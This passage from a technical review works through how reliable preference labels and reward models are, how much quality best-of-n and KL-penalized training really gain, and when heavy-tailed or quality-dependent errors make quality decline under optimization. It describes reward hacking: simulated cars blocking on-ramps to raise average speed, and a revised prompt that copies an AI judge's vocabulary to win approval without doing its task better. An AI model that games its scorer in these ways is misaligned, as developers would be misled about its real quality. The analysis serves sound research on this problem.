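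Other researchers have begun to use the same method on automatic judges. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies it to essay marks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in actual use.

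### Conditions that never vary

A generalizability study can only estimate the effect of a facet that it varies. If all the students in Brennan's writing example had written on the same single topic, the study could not have separated general writing skill from skill at that topic, because both would have appeared as differences between students. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) calls this "the problem of one" and describes the unvaried facet as hidden.

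In the writing example, an analysis with one topic and two raters would count the student-by-topic variance as signal and give a coefficient of (0.25 + 0.15)/0.48, or 0.83. For an investigator who cares about writing in general, the correct coefficient is 0.25/0.48, or 0.52. Brennan describes testing organizations that cite high correlations between raters from many separate analyses, each with one topic. Every one of those correlations is inflated in the same way, so repeating the study and averaging the results doesn't remove the inflation.

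Preference datasets often have one guideline and one pool of raters. If the guideline asks raters to reward thoroughness, all of them may favor longer answers, and the analysis will count that preference as part of an answer's quality. In the design study above, suppose 0.3 of the 1.0 in answer variance comes from the guideline and would change under another, equally reasonable guideline. With unlimited raters on one occasion, the developer would still calculate a coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for quality as judged across reasonable guidelines is 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. The guideline's 0.3 belongs to the shared error B from the previous section, so extra raters won't remove it. Brennan's remedy is a second study that varies the hidden facet. It can be much smaller than the main one, so a developer could have some of the answers labeled again under a different guideline or by different people.

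Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for such an effect of the rater pool in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, so a developer who had hired only one pool would have seen no disagreement. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one pool called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

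Random error could account for many of these reversals, because two raters sometimes make the same mistake by chance. If every rater independently picked the better answer 82% of the time and nobody declared a tie, crowdworkers and experts would still contradict each other on about 9% of the pairs where both groups were unanimous. Showing a lasting difference between experts and crowdworkers would require more raters per pool.

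Jha also ranked the six chatbots in the dataset by each pool's labels and got the same order. This is only weak evidence that the choice of pool doesn't matter for a reward model, because a reward model learns from individual labels, while a ranking averages over thousands of pairs, so that disagreements in opposite directions cancel. The ranking was also stable partly because there were only six chatbots. Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten, switching pools would move at least one chatbot with a probability of 0.86.

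### Error or a difference in values

In the design study, 0.4 of the variance came from lasting disagreements between raters about particular answers, and the calculation counted all of it as error. Researchers disagree about whether that is fair. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out both positions as statistical models, one in which each item has a single true label that annotators depart from, and another in which each annotator has their own true label for the item.

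The case for a single correct answer is strongest for factual questions. Chew and colleagues imagine an annotator who twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The annotator is consistent but wrong, perhaps for lack of medical knowledge, and nobody would want a chatbot to treat the error as a legitimate point of view. The same goes for an annotator who keeps preferring code that doesn't run.

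The case for individual truths is stronger for hate speech, tone or personal advice. Participants in the memory study judged answers to their own questions, and those answers drew on stored information about their lives. If one of them disliked an answer that used this information, approval from ten strangers would not be better evidence of what that person wanted. Averaging such judgments and treating the differences as noise discards information a developer would need to serve different people well. Chew and colleagues offer a test of which model better fits a given set of labels.

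Both positions assume that raters have a view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that often they don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In one preference dataset, an annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. Because they selected only cases with differences this large, the numbers don't show how common such ratings are.

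Unstable choices can still carry information. If someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and a Bradley-Terry model can represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions that people form on the spot, but they object that the instability can be biased in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

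Consistency checks also miss disagreement about what the rating criteria mean. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently and score well on a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy here is a better guideline, whereas a real difference in values might justify different chatbots for different users. The answer-by-rater variance would be 0.4 in either case, so a developer couldn't choose the remedy from that number alone.

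The choice of universe determines whether that 0.4 counts as error. It does if the developer wants to know what people in general prefer, and one rating by one person then has a coefficient of 0.50. If the developer is interested only in this particular person's preferences, the rater is a fixed facet and the 0.4 joins the universe score, so the same rating has a coefficient of 1.4/2.0, or 0.70. Four ratings by that person raise the coefficients to 0.65 and 0.90, respectively.

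A standard reward model gives each answer one score for all users, so the 0.4 counts as error even if every rater is right about their own preferences. Even if the model learned the average preference perfectly, from unlimited raters and occasions, its scores would correlate with one person's lasting preferences at only √(1.0/1.4), or 0.85. Doing better would require information about the person asking. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gets this information from the user's stored memories. It predicted people's clear preferences 72.8% of the time, against an average of 58.8% for existing reward models, but it also had the advantage of training on the same kind of judgments.

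## How much gain a given reliability allows

When a developer selects answers by their scores, reliability determines exactly how much better the selected answers really are, provided that quality and error are independent and both normally distributed. If the error is merely uncorrelated with quality, reliability gives only a lower limit on the improvement, and that limit becomes useless after a few dozen draws.

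Below, ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, Var(X)/Var(S), among answers to the same prompt. When all the error is random, ρ equals the reliability of classical test theory. When some of the error is shared, ρ still treats it as error, so it equals the square of the validity rather than the reliability. In the earlier example of twenty raters who all liked long answers, the reliability was 0.95 but ρ is 0.76.

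### Normal quality and independent normal error

Measure X and S from their averages, so that both have mean zero. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of X and S is Var(X). Now consider the difference X − ρS. Its covariance with S is Var(X) − ρVar(S), which is zero by the definition of ρ. Two jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so knowing an answer's score says nothing about this difference, and its average is zero at every score. Therefore

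E[X | S = s] = ρs

If the reliability ρ is 0.66, answers that score 3 points above the mean are on average about 2 points better than the mean, and the remaining point is error. Psychometricians call this Kelley's formula, after Truman Kelley, and use it to adjust extreme test scores toward the mean. Gao and colleagues prove the same identity for reward models. They also show that it holds approximately when quality is normally distributed and the error, whatever its distribution, stays within a narrow range.

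The identity holds at every score, so it also holds on average for any method that chooses answers by score alone:

true gain = ρ × proxy gain

Best-of-n and the ideal solution of KL-penalized reinforcement learning are both such methods. With ρ at 0.66, the developer gets 66% of the apparent improvement, whether the optimization is weak or strong. A low ρ makes this fraction small but can't make it negative. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, the gold reward (the stand-in for true quality in their experiments) would always rise with the proxy score. It didn't, so their reward models must have had some other kind of error as well.

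### What best-of-n gains

Let m be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The winning answer's expected score is then sd(S) · m above average. Multiplying by ρ gives its expected quality, and since sd(S) = sd(X)/√ρ, this simplifies to

true gain = √ρ · sd(X) · m

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) gives the same result in terms of the two variances. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) states it as a share of the gain from a perfect scorer. That share equals √ρ, the correlation between score and quality within a prompt. The paper uses this as a baseline for a real AI judge with a correlation of 0.27. The judge should have recovered 27% of the possible gain, but it recovered 21%. Its tie rate was 67%, while the formula assumes that no two answers get the same score.

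The table measures gains in standard deviations of true quality. It uses ρ = 0.66, which is the reliability of a single rater under the normal model used earlier if two raters agree on 73% of pairs.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain with a perfect scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.17 | 1.43 | 1.77 |
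| 32 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 1.68 | 2.07 |

Sixteen draws with this scorer gain about as much as eight with a perfect one. The loss is fairly mild because the gain depends on the square root of ρ. Even at a reliability of 0.40, sixteen draws still gain 1.12. For any scorer, additional draws soon add little. With this scorer, going from 4 to 32 draws doubles the true gain from 0.84 to 1.68, but doubling it again would take more than 30,000 draws.

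Proxy gain is a poor way to compare two reward models. With sixteen draws and scores in the same units as quality, a scorer with a reliability of 0.40 has a proxy gain of 2.79, compared with 2.17 for the more reliable scorer. The less reliable scorer's scores contain more error, so they are more spread out and the highest of the sixteen tends to be higher.

These are averages, and individual selections vary considerably. Among answers with the same score, true quality still has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), which is 0.58 when ρ is 0.66. A perfect scorer choosing from eight answers would return a below-average one only when all eight were below average, which happens on one prompt in 256. A scorer with ρ of 0.66 returns a below-average answer on about 6% of prompts.

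Range restriction reduces the gain because the answers differ less in quality and the scorer is less reliable. In the earlier example, going from a mixture of chatbots to a single one lowered the standard deviation of the scores from 10 to 6 and their reliability from 0.80 to 0.44. A developer who used the figures for the mixture would expect best-of-16 to improve quality by about 14 points, but the actual improvement on the single chatbot would be under 5 points.

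### The limit in nats

A more general limit, in terms of KL divergence, covers reinforcement learning, where the best-of-n formula doesn't apply. It rests on an inequality from information theory. For any quantity f that depends on the answer, the average of f under the optimized system is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the original system.

Take f = t · X for some positive number t, with X again measured from its average. If X is normal with standard deviation σ, the logarithm comes to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

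gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so it is true for the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 · KL)/σ. The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2 · KL)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this short proof and adds a second limit, set by the number of comparisons in the training data. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the KL limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A better algorithm can't exceed this limit, but a different starting system might raise it, because the limit is higher if the starting system occasionally produces an answer far better than a normal distribution would predict.

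With σ as the standard deviation of true quality, σ√(2 · KL) limits even a developer with a perfect scorer. An imperfect scorer has a lower limit. Apply the inequality to the score, whose standard deviation is sd(S), and multiply by ρ:

true gain ≤ sd(X) · √(2ρ · KL)

In the normal case, unreliability limits gain as if the KL divergence were multiplied by the reliability, ρ. With ρ at 0.66, a developer who optimizes to a KL divergence of 3 nats can gain as much as one with a perfect scorer who optimizes to about 2.

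The ideal solution of KL-penalized reinforcement learning reaches this limit exactly. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(S/β) shifts its average up by Var(S)/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence is Var(S)/(2β²), and substituting that into the formula gives the same shift. Best-of-n reaches 91% to 93% of the limit at the values of n in the table. Practical reinforcement learning can fall well short, because some of its KL divergence can come from changes that affect neither the score nor the quality.

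### Error that is only uncorrelated with quality

Independence is a strong assumption about a reward model's error. It means that the error has the same distribution for excellent answers as for terrible ones, and for ordinary answers as for strange ones. Zero correlation is a much weaker assumption, and any reward model whose scores correlate positively with quality can satisfy it after rescaling. Multiplying the scores by a constant chosen so that the covariance of S and X equals Var(X) makes the error, S − X, uncorrelated with X. The squared correlation between score and quality is still ρ.

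*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example of how a good correlation can mislead. In a traffic simulator, a program controls a few self-driving cars to improve the flow of traffic among human drivers, and it is rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. When everyone drives normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. After optimization, the self-driving cars block the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway speeds up enough to raise the average, while the cars on the ramps stand still. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation contained hardly any information about what would happen if cars did.

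To find how bad this can get for best-of-n, let w be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The average of w under the original system is 1. Optimization therefore changes the average of any quantity by that quantity's covariance with w. Apply this to the error:

change in average error = Cov(E, w) ≤ sd(E) · sd(w)

The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says only that a correlation can't exceed 1. For best-of-n, w is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the answer's place in the ranking. The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so the variance of w is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The proxy gain is the true gain plus the change in error, and therefore

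true gain ≥ proxy gain − sd(E) · (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

When ρ = 0.66 and quality has a standard deviation of 1, sd(E) is 0.72. The next table uses the same normally distributed scores and proxy gains as the first.

| n | Most that error can add to the proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Lowest true gain possible with these scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
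| 16 | 1.93 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 2.80 | −0.26 | −0.25 |

The guarantee is highest at six draws, where it is 0.48, and falls below zero at 24 draws. It must eventually turn negative because the possible contribution of error grows roughly as the square root of n/2, while the proxy gain grows only as the square root of 2 log n. With ρ at 0.40, the guarantee turns negative at nine draws, and with ρ at 0.81, it stays positive until a little under 60 draws.

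The figures in this table are a new calculation, but the inequality behind the guarantee is a special case of a theorem that Laidlaw and colleagues proved. Their theorem covers any change to the system and needs only the correlation between proxy and true reward, the proxy gain, and the variance of w (the chi-squared divergence).

The guarantee might seem too pessimistic to matter, since Cauchy-Schwarz allows the error to line up perfectly with w. The last column of the table shows otherwise. Its figures come from a slightly sharper argument. The part of w that rises in a straight line with the score can't do unexpected harm, because ρ already fixes how much of that rise is quality. Only the rest of w leaves the error any freedom. If V is the variance of w, then for normal scores and a standard deviation of 1 for quality

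lowest true gain = √ρ · m − √(1 − ρ) · √(V − m²)

For each n, some scorer reaches this value exactly. For n = 32, let z be the score in standard deviations above average, let Φ(z) be the share of answers that score lower, and suppose quality is

X = 0.18 + 1.18z − 5.63 · Φ(z)³¹

For most answers the last term is close to zero, and quality rises with the score. Quality peaks about 1.3 standard deviations above the average score and then drops. Nearly all the answers in the top 2.6% are worse than average. A phrase could have much the same effect if it occurs in a few percent of answers and adds several points to the score without helping the reader.

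This invented scorer has a correlation of 0.81 with quality, the same as the scorer in the first table, and its scores have the same normal distribution. Under best-of-n, its true gain is 0.74 at four draws, peaks at 0.76 at five, and then falls to 0.34 at sixteen and −0.25 at thirty-two. Its proxy gain rises throughout, exactly as the first scorer's does. A developer who knew only the reliability and the proxy gains couldn't tell which scorer they had, although the first is safe at any n and the second eventually chooses answers worse than a random draw.

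Reliability is therefore a weak basis for a stopping rule. It can justify a small amount of optimization, up to 23 draws in this example, but it doesn't show that the 24th draw does harm. With independent normal error, the 24th draw helps. The guarantee also depends on measuring ρ against true quality. If the developer measures agreement among raters who share a bias, the true ρ is lower than the measured value, and the guarantee covers fewer draws.

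Reinforcement learning has the same problem, and the choice of divergence matters. KL divergence averages log w over the optimized system's answers, while the chi-squared divergence averages w − 1. An answer that has become 100 times more likely (w = 100) counts for 4.6 in the first average and 99 in the second. A system can therefore have a small KL divergence while fairly often giving answers that were once extremely rare, and the original correlation is least informative about those answers. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the square root of the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, with more weight on the penalty when the correlation is lower.

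Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, with a large reward model standing in for true quality. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The KL results varied by 0.27 between training runs, so the difference between the two penalties could be chance, but either was clearly better than none. Their theorem lets a developer avoid a loss, but they caution that whether it also guarantees a gain depends on the case.

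### Bounds based on coverage

Other theorists have asked how far best-of-n falls short of some better system. The shortfall depends on coverage, which is how readily the original system produces the answers that the better system would give. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage with a coefficient C. They divide the better system's probability of giving an answer by the original's, then average this ratio over the better system's answers. If the better system gives only the top tenth of the original's answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 10. A larger C means that good answers are harder to find.

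Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

Here R is the largest possible reward and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original system's answers. The bound holds once n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows with n, because more draws are also more likely to include a rare answer that the reward model greatly overrates. It grows as the square root of n, like the penalty in the best-of-n guarantee.

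They also show that this growth does occur in some cases and is not just a weakness of the proof. For a given level of error, there are reward models for which best-of-n loses about √(n · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The n that balances the two terms grows only as (1/ε)^(2/3). They note that in practice a developer may have no way of knowing this value, particularly for an individual prompt.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue against measuring average reward, because reward models learn from comparisons and the size of a true reward may have no clear meaning. They instead measure win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the original system. They measure the scorer's error by how often it puts two of the original system's answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n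 with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal for average reward. But the error term still grows with n, now in proportion to it, so too many draws can still do harm.

The two results differ largely because a rare, extremely bad answer can lower an average a lot but counts as only one loss in a win rate. Someone who wants a chatbot that people usually prefer might reasonably use win rate. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the average seems safer, because a dangerous answer should count for more than a dull one.

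Neither bound helps much in choosing n for a scorer as noisy as the one in the tables, which puts about 20% of pairs in the wrong order. Leaving aside the unspecified constant and the logarithm, Sriraman and Block's error term is 20% times n, which reaches 100%, the largest possible shortfall in win rate, at five draws. Huang and colleagues' error term is 1.4 standard deviations of quality at four draws, more than even a perfect scorer would gain. The theorems show that too many draws can do harm and how fast that harm can grow, but they have to hold for the worst reward model with a given error rate, and most reward models are presumably better than that.

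Both papers propose ways to keep drawing answers without optimizing harder. In Sriraman and Block's simpler method, the developer picks a fraction, such as the top tenth by score, and the system returns a random answer from that fraction no matter how many answers it has drawn. Extra draws then only make the cutoff more accurate.

### Error that changes and error that stays

In a single round of best-of-n, where each answer is scored once, it makes no difference whether an answer's error would be the same if it were scored again. A human rater's error partly changes with each scoring, while an ordinary reward model's error stays fixed, even if it began as a random mistake in a training label. If both errors have the same distribution, the winner is equally likely to have won because of error in either case. With ρ at 0.66 and sixteen draws, the expected true gain is 1.43 for both.

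Scoring the answers again raises the gain only if the error is redrawn each time. In that case, the average of four scorings has a reliability of 0.89 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the gain from sixteen draws rises from 1.43 to 1.66. If the error is fixed, all four scorings are identical and the gain doesn't change.

Reinforcement learning scores similar answers many times, so it averages out error that is redrawn with each scoring. Suppose a type of answer is worth 6 points and the scorer sometimes gives it 8 and sometimes 4. Training will sometimes raise its probability and sometimes lower it, and over many rounds the net effect will match a score of 6. If the scorer always gives it 8, the error pushes in the same direction every round and doesn't average out. In the ideal KL-penalized solution, redrawn error with an average of zero has no effect, and the optimized system gains the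 full sd(X) · √(2 · KL). Fixed normal error multiplies that gain by √ρ. At 2 nats and a ρ of 0.66, the true gain is 2.00 · sd(X) with redrawn error and 1.62 · sd(X) with fixed error. In practice, redrawn error still makes training need more samples.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same distinction for verifiers, programs that mark answers right or wrong and reward the system accordingly. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the training signal is weaker but still favors right answers. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, which the system can learn to produce.

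In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can merely slow training, make it level off early or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. The paper concludes that developers need to know the pattern of a verifier's errors as well as its overall error rate. The same problem arose with the two scorers that had equal reliability but opposite results.

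Repeated optimization against a fixed scorer can exploit the scorer's errors even if nobody retrains the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes a single best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the system, from repeated revision of a prompt that the system will use again. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects, its actual task. Because the wording was now part of the prompt, every later answer could benefit from the judge's error.

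## Why the shape of the error decides whether quality declines

More draws always help when a scorer's error is normal and independent of quality, but they can do harm when the error is merely uncorrelated with quality. If the error is independent of quality but not normal, whether more draws do harm depends on how common very large errors are, which reliability doesn't measure.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to a question are right and half are wrong. Right answers have a true quality of 1 and wrong ones a quality of 0, so quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. Three scorers each add independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they all have a reliability of 0.50. One has normal error. Another has Laplace error, which gets rarer by the same factor with every further step from zero. The remaining scorer has Student-t error with three degrees of freedom,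 and its extreme errors are much more common because the density falls only as the fourth power of the error's size. A numerical calculation gives the chance that best-of-n returns a right answer:

| n | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| 16 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 94% | 88% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 94% | 75% |
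| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 94% | 63% |

With Student-t error, accuracy peaks at about 95% near ten draws and then falls towards 50%. At four draws, this scorer does slightly better than the other two, because all three have the same standard deviation and a distribution with a few huge errors must have smaller ordinary errors to match it. A developer who compared the scorers only at small n would therefore choose the one that does worst at large n.

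An answer that scores 3 has an error of 2 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong. Under normal error, an error of 2 is about 22,000 times as likely as an error of 3, so the answer is almost certainly right. Under Laplace error, an error of 2 is 17 times as likely, and this factor is the same for every score above 1. Under Student-t error, the factor is 4.7 at a score of 3 and only 1.5 at a score of 10. An answer that scores 10 is right 60% of the time, which is not much more often than an unscored answer. A larger n produces more of these very high scores.

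A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Student-t error is heavy-tailed. Normal and Laplace error are light-tailed, although Laplace is on the borderline.

### Best-of-n as an average over score ranks

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general account of when best-of-n declines. Let u again be an answer's place in the ranking by score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that place. Since the winner's place has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the expected quality of the winner is

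V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

At n = 64, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1% of answers about half the time. One more draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner, so its effect depends mostly on the slope of Q near u = n/(n + 1). For example, whether the hundredth draw helps depends mainly on whether quality is still rising around the 99th percentile of scores.

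Gui and colleagues prove that V can't have more turning points than Q. If quality rises with score across the whole range, more draws never lower V. If quality rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same or falls from the start. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000, but it can then outweigh the benefit of accurate scoring lower down.

The top end of Q is easy to work out when the error is independent and quality has a maximum and a minimum. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the tail. An answer of quality r needs r less error to reach a given score, and that makes it about exp(λr) times as likely to get there as an answer of quality zero. Among extremely high scores, then, each quality level has its original share multiplied by exp(λr). There are three cases:

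| Error | λ | Average quality as n grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Grows without limit | Rises to the best quality available |
| Laplace with scale b | 1/b | Levels off between the average and the best |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student-t | 0 | Returns to the original average |

Independent error is safe exactly when the logarithm of its density is concave, meaning that it never bends upward. Increasing n in best-of-n then never lowers expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality. Normal and Laplace densities both meet this condition. For any independent error that doesn't, there is some mix of good and bad answers for which a higher score means lower expected quality over part of the score range.

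Gui and colleagues then ran simulations with up to 512 draws. Quality was uniformly distributed with a standard deviation of 1. They set the size of the error so that score and quality correlated at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 (a ρ between 0.25 and 0.90), and used 20,000 sets of answers for each combination of error distribution and correlation. Normal error never produced a decline in quality, and Laplace error produced only plateaus. Student-t error with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations.

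Six degrees of freedom is a plausible case, because errors more than four standard deviations above average still affect only about one answer in 740, even though they are about 43 times as common as under a normal distribution. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at 12 draws and had fallen by 0.50 standard deviations at 512 draws. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 32 draws and fell by 0.30. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 128 draws and fell by 0.02, which few developers would notice. Reliability therefore matters within a given shape of error, but a developer can't infer the shape from the reliability.

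The distribution of quality also affects whether quality declines. When Gui and colleagues replaced a uniform distribution of quality with a normal one, which has no maximum, quality declined in 17 of 54 combinations instead of 24. Without a maximum, a very high score can more easily come from an excellent answer.

Even a small amount of heavy-tailed error eventually brings quality back to its average as the number of draws grows. Suppose a scorer has normal error on all but one answer in 10,000, and heavy-tailed error on that one. At 100 draws, the heavy-tailed error can change the expected quality of the winner by at most 1% of the range of quality. A developer who tested the scorer up to 100 draws would see quality rising and could easily miss the problem. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that no best-of-n curve up to a given n can rule out a decline at some larger n.

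### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can make rare high-scoring outputs more likely, without waiting to draw them by chance. In theory, a KL penalty should prevent this by discouraging large departures from the original system. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail when the original system's scores are heavy-tailed, because other systems can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

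Their construction takes the answers that score above a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. Since each of those answers scores at least t, together they add about c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original chance of a score above t

For heavy-tailed scores, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises.

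For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. If a system gives answers scoring above 1,000 half a percent of the time, its average score rises by at least about 5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats from the original system. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 200,000 times, its average rises by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.00014 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 5 points would require a divergence of at least 12.5 nats.

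Meanwhile, true quality has hardly moved. If quality is normally distributed, it can change by at most 0.38 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.07 nats, and by at most 0.02 at 0.00014 nats. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the score can go arbitrarily high while quality stays where it started. This part of their argument doesn't require the error to be independent of quality.

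The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a system. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With an ordinary penalty, they think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, because the easiest way to raise the score may then be to give up ordinary quality for more extreme errors. Giving the score an upper limit would prevent the catastrophe, but it could hide real differences between very good answers.

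If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering β keeps raising average quality. The ideal KL-penalized system multiplies each answer's probability by exp(S/β), which is exp(X/β) times exp(E/β). Because E is independent of X, the second factor doesn't favor any level of quality, so average quality is the same as a perfect scorer would give at the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality rises without limit as β falls if quality is unbounded.

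They state this for light-tailed error in general, but the argument works only if exp(E/β) has a finite average. The average is always finite for normal error and never finite for error with a heavy upper tail. For Laplace error, it is finite only when β is larger than the scale b, so Laplace error is again an intermediate case.

Kwa and colleagues find nearly the same split without using KL divergence, in a system that picks a random answer from those scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to its original level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's. Average quality instead grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality is unbounded.

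Limits on some other divergences are harder to get around. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.07 nats but the chi-squared divergence is about 25,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study scores whose chance of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence, a family that includes a logarithmic version of the chi-squared divergence, also limits how far the average score can rise. They also show that under best-of-n the score grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). These results limit how inflated scores can become, which reduces the possible damage but doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

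### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the scores of two open reward models are probably light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short answers from a small Llama chatbot were approximately normal. So were the scores that a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but a chatbot's answers are a more realistic test.

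This is reassuring about ordinary use but limited evidence about heavy optimization. A sample of 16,000 answers is unlikely to include an answer that the chatbot gives once in a million times, and reinforcement learning can make such answers common. The test also measured scores, not errors. If the scores are light-tailed, the error usually is too, but it may still depend on quality.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the tail of the scores separately for each prompt and using it to decide how aggressively to select. This may be a useful precaution, but it doesn't show whether quality will decline, because the two scorers compared in the previous section had the same score distribution and reliability, yet selecting with only one of them ended up giving answers worse than a random draw.

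If reward models have light-tailed errors, the declines in quality that Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, and that answers with very large positive errors may have features people dislike. They also say that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

### When poor answers have larger errors

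Kwa and colleagues give an example to show how little dependence it takes. Quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get no error at all. At every level of quality the error averages zero. But a score of 8 without any error requires an answer eight standard deviations better than average, whereas a mediocre answer needs an error of only about four of its own standard deviations. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to mediocre answers. As the threshold rises, average quality approaches 1, the best that a mediocre answer can be, although quality itself has no upper limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but among mediocre answers the better ones need less error to reach a high score.)

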